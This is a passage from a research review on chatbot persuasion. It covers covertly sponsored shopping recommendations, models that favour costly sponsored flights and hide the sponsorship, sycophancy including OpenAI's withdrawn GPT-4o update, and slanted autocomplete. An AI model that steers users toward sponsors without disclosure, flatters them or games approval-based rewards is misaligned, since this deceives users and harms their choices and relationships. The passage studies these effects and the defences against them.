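| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Covert chat persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a product is chosen with the intervention minus the probability without it. Chat by itself made little difference, since the gap between the first two rows was not statistically significant. Compared with chat placement, the instruction to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly.

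Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. So most people who failed to detect the promotion had not suspected it.

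Covert persuasion was less effective because the chatbots toned down their pitches, but it still beat chat placement by 13.8 points. A shop that wanted to avoid suspicion would lose some sponsored sales but keep a substantial advantage.

Satisfaction ratings did not reveal any of this, since participants in every chat condition rated the experience more highly than those who used search. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That result is consistent with its claim that ads do not affect answers, but it is weak evidence for the claim because people can be satisfied with an assistant that is steering them.

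### Why a label may not change the choice

The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but the 5.7-point fall in sponsored choices was not statistically significant. They may still have reduced sponsored choices, since a rough calculation from the standard errors puts the effect between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of about 1. Participants in the two conditions were also recruited separately, one group in January and the other in February. If the 5.7-point estimate is right, the labels removed about a sixth of the effect of persuasion.

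Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not use them to judge the chatbot's arguments. Their analysis of the conversations makes this plausible. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but they also warned users about the other books and described them briefly and flatly. The warnings and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of users choosing a sponsored book. A "Sponsored" label appears beside the promoted book and does not mark the lukewarm descriptions of the others. The researchers did not randomize the chatbots' tactics, so this is a correlation, and some conversations may have led the chatbot to sell harder and also made the user more likely to agree.

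Labeling a product as sponsored also doesn't give the shopper unbiased advice to use instead. Someone who learns that one of five books is sponsored still doesn't know which of the other four they would enjoy, and the chatbot has told them little about those. In some conversations, the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Others may have understood the label and not cared. The survey asked about bias, and someone who had read a clear warning might not call the promotion biased, so the 35.1% detection figure could understate how many people noticed the labels.

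### Whether the sponsored books were any worse

It would have been reasonable for readers not to mind being steered toward sponsored books. The software chose those books at random from the ones that matched a request, so on average they should have suited the reader about as well as the others. An assistant that steers someone from one good novel to another may do them no harm.

To measure how much participants valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered each of them $1 instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition. People in the persuasion condition were 7.4 points more likely to keep it than people in chat placement, but neither this nor any other difference between conditions was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that persuasion left people with books they valued less.

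But participants made this decision just after hearing the chatbot's pitch, which could have changed both their choice and how much they valued the book. Nobody measured whether they later enjoyed the book. Most people also took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. They may have put up so little resistance to the pitch because they didn't much care which book they got.

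The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion condition, 3.2 points in chat placement and an insignificant 1.2 points in search. Roughly 38% had kept the book in the persuasion conditions, so a 5-point fall means about one in eight of them changed their minds. The fall was the same for people who had seen labels, which suggests that they learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. They may also have been reacting to the word "manipulation", or to being in a study about it.

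Outside an experiment, products aren't sponsored at random. A sponsored product could be a better match if advertisers pay to reach the people most likely to want it, or worse value if a high profit margin funds the promotion. The harm is easier to see when two products are nearly identical and the sponsored one costs more.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 language models that the models were working for a flight booking site and should give priority to certain airlines, which paid the site a commission. The instruction encouraged the models to favour the sponsors but didn't require it. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

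Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, a simulated customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. On average, the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out that the alternative was sponsored |
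|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of these models to recommend the sponsor and the least likely to reveal the sponsorship. So a model that usually doesn't recommend a sponsor won't necessarily disclose the sponsorship. The models told no detectable lies about prices, journey times or stops, so checking those facts would not have exposed the bias.

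Customers who seemed well off got the expensive recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those who seemed poor. A shopper who mentions a well-paid job may therefore get worse advice.

A shop cannot rely on instructions alone to make a model protect its customers. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, sometimes in over 90% of cases.

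Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open models that were not in the original study and two OpenAI models that were, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%, so the basic finding held. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed the recommendations, but raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points.

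The figures depend heavily on how researchers classify the replies. Both teams used another language model to classify them. On one set of 1,000 replies, Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model they used as the judge. Judges disagreed even more about whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship, so the right-hand column of the table is only a rough guide. The models tested in both studies are also no longer the newest, so each company's current models would need separate tests.

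### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tried adding a short request to the customer's message. The table gives the share of sponsored recommendations after each one.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
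| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. For GPT-4o, it worked much better than an instruction from the booking site to serve only the customer, which reduced the rate from 45% to 26%. But the table doesn't account for the whole reduction, because the request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone produced most of the reduction, and nobody tested a table without it.

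The rule probably works because it gives the model an explicit target that matches the customer's goal. A model told to "pick the cheapest" has almost no room to favour a sponsor, unlike one told only "Help me get to Mumbai". Shoppers can set such a target whenever they can state what they want in an easily checked form, such as the lowest price for a given size or the longest guarantee.

Novels are harder to compare in a table, but a table might still help because it would give every book the same space. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, thin descriptions of rival books were one of the strongest predictors of participants choosing a sponsored book. However, the chatbot would fill in the table and could describe the sponsored book too favorably there too. A table also can't include products that the shop never gave the model.

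The test involved no human shoppers, so it can't show how many people would think of asking. Most of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed no bias, so they would have had no reason to ask. A shop could also give its assistant a firmer instruction than the mild one in these tests.

Comparing prices is little help to someone who should not buy the product at all. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, a simulated user in financial trouble asked for help from a model whose sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues counted a promotion in all 200 replies from the two OpenAI models and in 95.8% of those from the open models. They counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan", which could include some warnings against such loans. They checked 30 replies and concluded that false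 positives were rare, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

### Where readers want ads, and what the law requires

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. More than a third worried about trust and objectivity, including about hidden ads. The sample was small, and respondents had little experience of such ads.

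In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and made four versions of each, with the same ad placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Readers compared these actual answers in pairs, once with the ad labelled as sponsored and once without a label. The researchers converted the results into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a position that readers neither favoured nor disliked would score 0.25.

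| Position of the ad | Unlabelled | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Readers disliked ads that came first, with or without a label. They preferred labelled ads after the answer, where ChatGPT usually puts them, and unlabelled ads late in the text, where they probably interrupted less. A company that relied on such ratings could therefore end up putting unlabelled ads where they blend in best. Readers never compared a labelled ad with an unlabelled one, so the study doesn't show which they would prefer.

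In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. Under its 2015 policy, quoted by Xu and colleagues, ads that people can't identify as ads "are deceptive if they mislead consumers into believing they are independent". Wu and colleagues write that the FTC applies the same principle to rankings that look objective but depend on payment. A real shop that copied the unlabelled persuasion condition would probably break these rules.

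The labelled condition is a harder case because people were told which books the chatbot was promoting, as the policy seems to require, and more than half still chose one. The FTC has also warned companies against hiding or obscuring important information, which might cover an assistant that plays down every unsponsored product. But to prove that an assistant did this, a regulator would need to know what it would have written without the sponsor.

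Xu and colleagues propose a design that would make this easier to establish. The model finishes its answer, and the company then inserts ads without changing the answer's sentences. Advertisers write the ads, and the company checks them in advance. With this design, the label would cover everything the sponsor had paid for. An auditor could test whether a company kept its answers independent of its ads by repeatedly asking the same questions on accounts with and without ads and comparing how often advertisers' products appeared in the answers.

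## Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot tuned on people's ratings can learn to side with its user without anyone instructing it to, whereas a shop has to instruct its assistant to favour a sponsor. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks who was right may think the reply is impartial when this training has biased it in their favour.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

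During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

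An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user who skipped a friend's wedding to save money asks whether the friend is overreacting. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Share of the total score that comes from approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
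| 30% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once approval makes up more than about 43% of the score. A developer who tested only 0% and 30% would see the candid reply score higher both times. In real training the shift would be more gradual, because the gap between candid and flattering replies varies by prompt.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it also measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to explain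 known limitations when it announces updates.

Reddit discussions collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) include an account of people who no longer found ChatGPT reassuring once they came to believe that its people-pleasing was intentional. They were partly right, because OpenAI chose to train on approval, although it did not intend the flattery.

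### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average. They also affirmed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work.

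Most of those models now have successors, but chatbots still tend to agree with their users. In November, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reported that an unmodified model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a published test, compared with 54.8% for a version set up to be objective and 89.5% for one set up to be strongly sycophantic. Even an impartial adviser will agree with many views, so the objective version is a fairer baseline than zero. The unmodified model agreed about 17 percentage points more often than the objective version.

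Users can see a chatbot's tendency to agree by asking it opposite versions of the same question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests asking whether films are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter. Either version is likely to get an affirming reply, but few people would think to ask both. The paper also reports an experiment with 557 people in which an unmodified chatbot hindered discovery about as much as one told to flatter.

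### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that either sided with them or didn't. The model that sided with users endorsed them about as often as leading commercial systems do.

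Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. The table shows the difference in ratings between the flattering and critical conditions.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
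| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who received a critical reply were also more likely to apologize or admit fault in their messages to the other person (75%, compared with 50% after a flattering reply).

These experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Critical replies may therefore account for part of each difference, by making people feel less in the right. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt vindicated may in fact have been in the right.

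People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained its model on those ratings, or on return visits, would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

They also often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Most people would discount a friend's support because they know the friend is on their side. A chatbot seems to have no side, so its agreement can look like evidence. In the second experiment, flattery had a larger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. But participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

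In the second experiment, the researchers also told half the participants that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. People trusted the "AI" replies less and rated them lower in quality, but flattery affected their judgment of the conflict just as much under either label.

The preference for flattery seems to last beyond one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through three weeks of use, and most preferred the sycophantic AI because they felt understood. Participants also came to find dealing with other people harder and less satisfying.

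Other evidence is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic but made people's choices more alike on average, and more accurate on questions with a right answer. A more sycophantic version increased the similarity of choices by less. Naveed and Fain found that a chatbot's degree of sycophancy did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, though the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to lower people's confidence.

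These results may be consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues if the harm depends on what the chatbot can add. On a factual question, it can supply information the user lacks, which may outweigh its tendency to agree. In a quarrel, it has only one side's account. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to address the other person's perspective, which is what someone in a quarrel most often needs.

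### Telling people what a chatbot's motives are

In 2023, researchers at MIT and Arizona State University tested whether people believe what they hear about a chatbot's motives. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes the experiment, in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Each program was the same in all three groups.

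Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed what they were told, compared with 79% of those told that it was neutral and only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People who thought the chatbot was caring also rated its advice as more effective and wrote to it more warmly. The chatbot then replied more warmly, which could have confirmed their belief. This effect was stronger for the GPT-3 version.

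It may therefore be easier for a company to convince users that its chatbot cares about them than for a regulator to convince them that it doesn't. But the 56% who rejected the manipulative description weren't necessarily naive. They had spent half an hour with a chatbot that, as far as the report shows, wasn't built to deceive them. The experiment measured beliefs, ratings and tone, so it can't show whether people who expected manipulation were less likely to follow the advice.

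### A label that names the flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested an accurate warning instead. Their 2,610 participants each described a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. They randomly assigned participants to see no label or one of three, which stayed above the chat throughout:

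- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label added to the sycophancy label that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of the two longer labels, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
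|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The basic label had no significant effect on any outcome. The longer labels made people somewhat more sceptical of the chatbot, but did not reliably change how they judged their own behaviour or what they intended to do about it.

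This does not show that the labels had no influence. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. For feeling in the right, the 95% confidence intervals include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so they don't rule out an effect of that size. The labels' estimated effect on feeling in the right was also almost as large as their estimated effect on perceived objectivity, although only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant.

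Even so, the labels would leave most of the damage in place. A rough calculation from the margins of error in Cheng and colleagues' live chats suggests that flattery, compared with criticism, made people feel more in the right by about 0.63 standard deviations. On the best estimates, the longer labels would undo about an eighth of that, and at the most favourable ends of their intervals, less than a third. The results for willingness to repair are less clear, because flattery reduced it by only about 0.26 standard deviations and the most favourable value for the sycophancy label, 0.17, would undo most of that.

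### Why a warning may not help

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Flattery may work through feelings, and the labels did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. People may accept that flattery influences others but doubt that it influences them. Or a label may give them a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more.

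A 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, described in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), fits the first explanation. Participants played a guessing game with a computer that commented on their performance. The researchers told some of them, explicitly and repeatedly, that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Those participants still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than people who received generic comments.

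A simpler explanation is that users can't tell from the label whether they are right. Someone who learns that a chatbot might agree with them even when they are wrong has still read only arguments for their own side. Similarly, shoppers couldn't tell from sponsorship labels which unsponsored book they would have enjoyed.

The experiment tested one model, which was instructed to flatter. This matters less than it might, because the researchers based the instructions on those in Cheng and colleagues' study, where the flattering model endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do. A bigger limitation is that every participant saw a generic label during a single conversation. Someone who had repeatedly caught a chatbot flattering them might take the same label more seriously. The study also measured participants' intentions, not whether they later apologized.

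### Warnings in political discussions

Warnings have had mixed results in political discussions with chatbots. In a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot produced. But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning reduced a chatbot's influence by about half.

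In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect.

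The most obvious difference is that Orchinik and Rand's model argued against the participant's own view, except when that view was near the middle of the scale. A warning about such a model gives people a reason to keep their opinion, which they already want to do, whereas heeding a warning about flattery means doubting a conclusion they like.

It could also matter that Orchinik and Rand used a longer warning and measured opinions on public questions, where people may feel they have less at stake than in a quarrel with a friend. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same warning and randomizing whether the chatbot argues for or against them.

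### Asking in a different way

Users can also reduce sycophancy by changing how they phrase a request. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that phrasing affects how sycophantic a reply is, and that models agree more with users who sound certain. "Was it reasonable to skip the wedding?" should therefore get a more balanced answer than "I was obviously right to skip the wedding". A user could also describe a quarrel without saying which person they are, so that the model has no basis for favoring them.

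Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes people more willing to apologize. It also depends on the user suspecting a problem and describing the quarrel fairly, which is hard to do when angry. Developers could also help by training models to present several perspectives or ask questions before giving a view, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

### What California and New York require

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, relies partly on notices. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, operators must clearly tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always say that the chatbot is AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots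 2025)* (2025).

None of these notices mentions flattery, and they closely resemble the basic label that had no measurable effect. They may still be useful. California wants to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, and most of the adults in the experiment probably knew they were talking to an AI. The experiment also didn't include minors or conversations long enough to trigger a three-hour reminder.

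California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The new laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The notices may also change, because a bill that the Assembly passed on 31 August would amend the section that contains them (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*).

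New York has had a law on AI companions in force since 2025, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the bill for this second law in a discussion of warning labels, but it regulates chatbots' behaviour. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) forbids operators to provide minors with a chatbot that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The definition of a covered chatbot seems broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Operators must check that users are adults before giving them the features forbidden for minors.

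The label experiment somewhat supports this approach, since naming the flattery did little to protect people from it. But the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told Levy that such wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Another clause forbids replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. A chatbot that told a 16-year-old "I think you should apologize" might therefore break the law, even if the reply was meant to avoid flattery.

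Cheng and colleagues propose testing models for sycophancy before release, and a regulator could do this using the Reddit posts from their study. The test would also need posts where the forum sided with the poster, because otherwise a chatbot that always blamed the user would get a perfect score.

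## Writing assistants: warnings about slant and lessons in how they work

Flattering chatbots tend to reinforce what their users already think, but writing assistants can move people towards opinions they didn't hold, because they suggest what to say while someone is still working it out. An autocomplete tool predicts likely next words, and people mostly use it to write down their own thoughts faster. Whoever runs the tool, though, can instruct it to favour one side of an issue. Researchers have tried warning people that such a tool is slanted and, in separate experiments, teaching people how language models work.

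### Autocomplete that takes sides

In an early experiment, Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

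*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could press Tab to accept one. A third had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

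Everyone then rated their opinion from 1 to 5. People with the slanted autocomplete were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote without help. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and was shown a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the tool moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while those who wrote without it did not.

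Few people noticed the slant. Roughly three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most people denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The researchers therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither disclosure measurably reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

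The researchers deliberately slanted the tool, so the experiments show how people respond to slant but don't measure how slanted commercial tools are. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task, and the shift may fade.

### Coming to hold a view by writing it

Older psychological research found that changing what people write can change what they think. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons:

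- People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable.
- They may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote.
- Writing may bring one side's arguments to mind, so that those arguments come more easily when someone asks for an opinion.

The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these three, but all of them would help explain why the warnings failed. Suppose someone who is undecided about the death penalty accepts the suggestion above and adds two sentences of their own to support it. A warning gives them a reason to distrust the tool, but they now have an essay, partly in their own words, that argues for abolition.

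The list's weaker effect supports the idea that writing matters, but people may simply have paid more attention to the suggestions, which kept appearing as they wrote, than to the list, which they read once before they began. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. They may have put the suggested points into their own words, or just found the arguments convincing. Being convinced by an argument isn't necessarily a mistake, but the arguments they saw were chosen to favour one side.

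A short warning did work in Orchinik and Rand's political experiments, but their chatbot argued openly, so users could tell which claims to discount. An autocomplete suggestion, by contrast, is written in the user's voice and becomes part of their text. The warning's wording may also matter, but accounts of it differ. Science News likens the failed warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which doesn't mention slant, while Naaman recalls telling people that the AI was biased.

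Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning would work better if it appeared alongside the suggestions. Naaman usually writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. This seems sensible under any of the three explanations, since the writer would commit to their own view first, but the experiments didn't test it.

### A fuller explanation and more errors

Rismani and colleagues tested whether understanding a writing assistant helps people supervise it. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. Pressing Tab brought up to five suggestions, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five.

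Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it works, for example that a language model continues the text and that the tool filters the results before showing them. Afterwards, 79% of those who had watched the longer video knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the others.

| Outcome | Shorter video | Longer video | p-value |
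|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for ease of use (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained errors | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Accepted suggestions with errors, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |

The grammar checker Grammarly also flagged more errors in the better-informed group's finished letters, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Human raters found no significant difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone. Both groups were fairly selective, since a person accepting suggestions at random would have picked one with an error about 40% of the time.

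Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have led people to trust the tool too much, but the results are fragile. The difference in ease of use is not statistically significant after correcting for the five ratings compared. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that saw the shorter video and 42% of the other group. After the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted errors per word was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073).

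Their pilot study had suggested the opposite. Among its eight participants, 22% of the suggestions accepted by the less-informed group contained errors, compared with 11% for the better-informed group. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but the reversal shows how much these percentages can vary in small samples.

The main study provides stronger evidence that the explanation didn't help much than that it did harm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of accepted suggestions with errors runs from about zero to 16 percentage points worse for the better-informed group. The interval doesn't account for the imbalance in native language, but it makes a benefit as large as the pilot's look unlikely.

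### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson on 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. The lesson explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it. The control group read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

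| | Lesson | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Across both rows, students who read the lesson made the right decision about 4.6 of the eight recommendations on average, and the control group about 5.0. The lesson seems to have made students use ChatGPT less without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

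Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because that should have reduced their acceptance of wrong answers too. They may be dismissing this explanation too quickly, since acceptance of wrong answers did fall by 7 percentage points, and there were too few students to reliably distinguish that from the 18-point fall for correct answers. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had a similarly discouraging result when they urged people to be sceptical of an AI that classified images. According to TRR 318, the research project behind the study, the appeal did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

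The lesson took only about four minutes to read, and longer or more specific teaching might work better. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

### Machines, tools or companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, compared three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions.

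In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video were more inclined to think that language models have mental capacities such as intentions. The machine and tool videos did not have this effect, but they made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. On a seven-point scale, this confidence averaged 5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video, compared with 4.70 among people who watched no video.

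The second experiment tested reliance by having 604 participants answer eight difficult factual questions after reading responses from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves. For example, one said that divers could visit a sunken city and then that diving was banned there.

People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, if any. The machine video made people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all participants, and still agreed with 87% of the consistent ones.

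This extra caution couldn't have made people more accurate in the experiment, because the researchers had made contradictory answers correct as often as consistent ones. It would help in ordinary use if contradictory answers are wrong more often than consistent ones there.

### Building a model and practising checks

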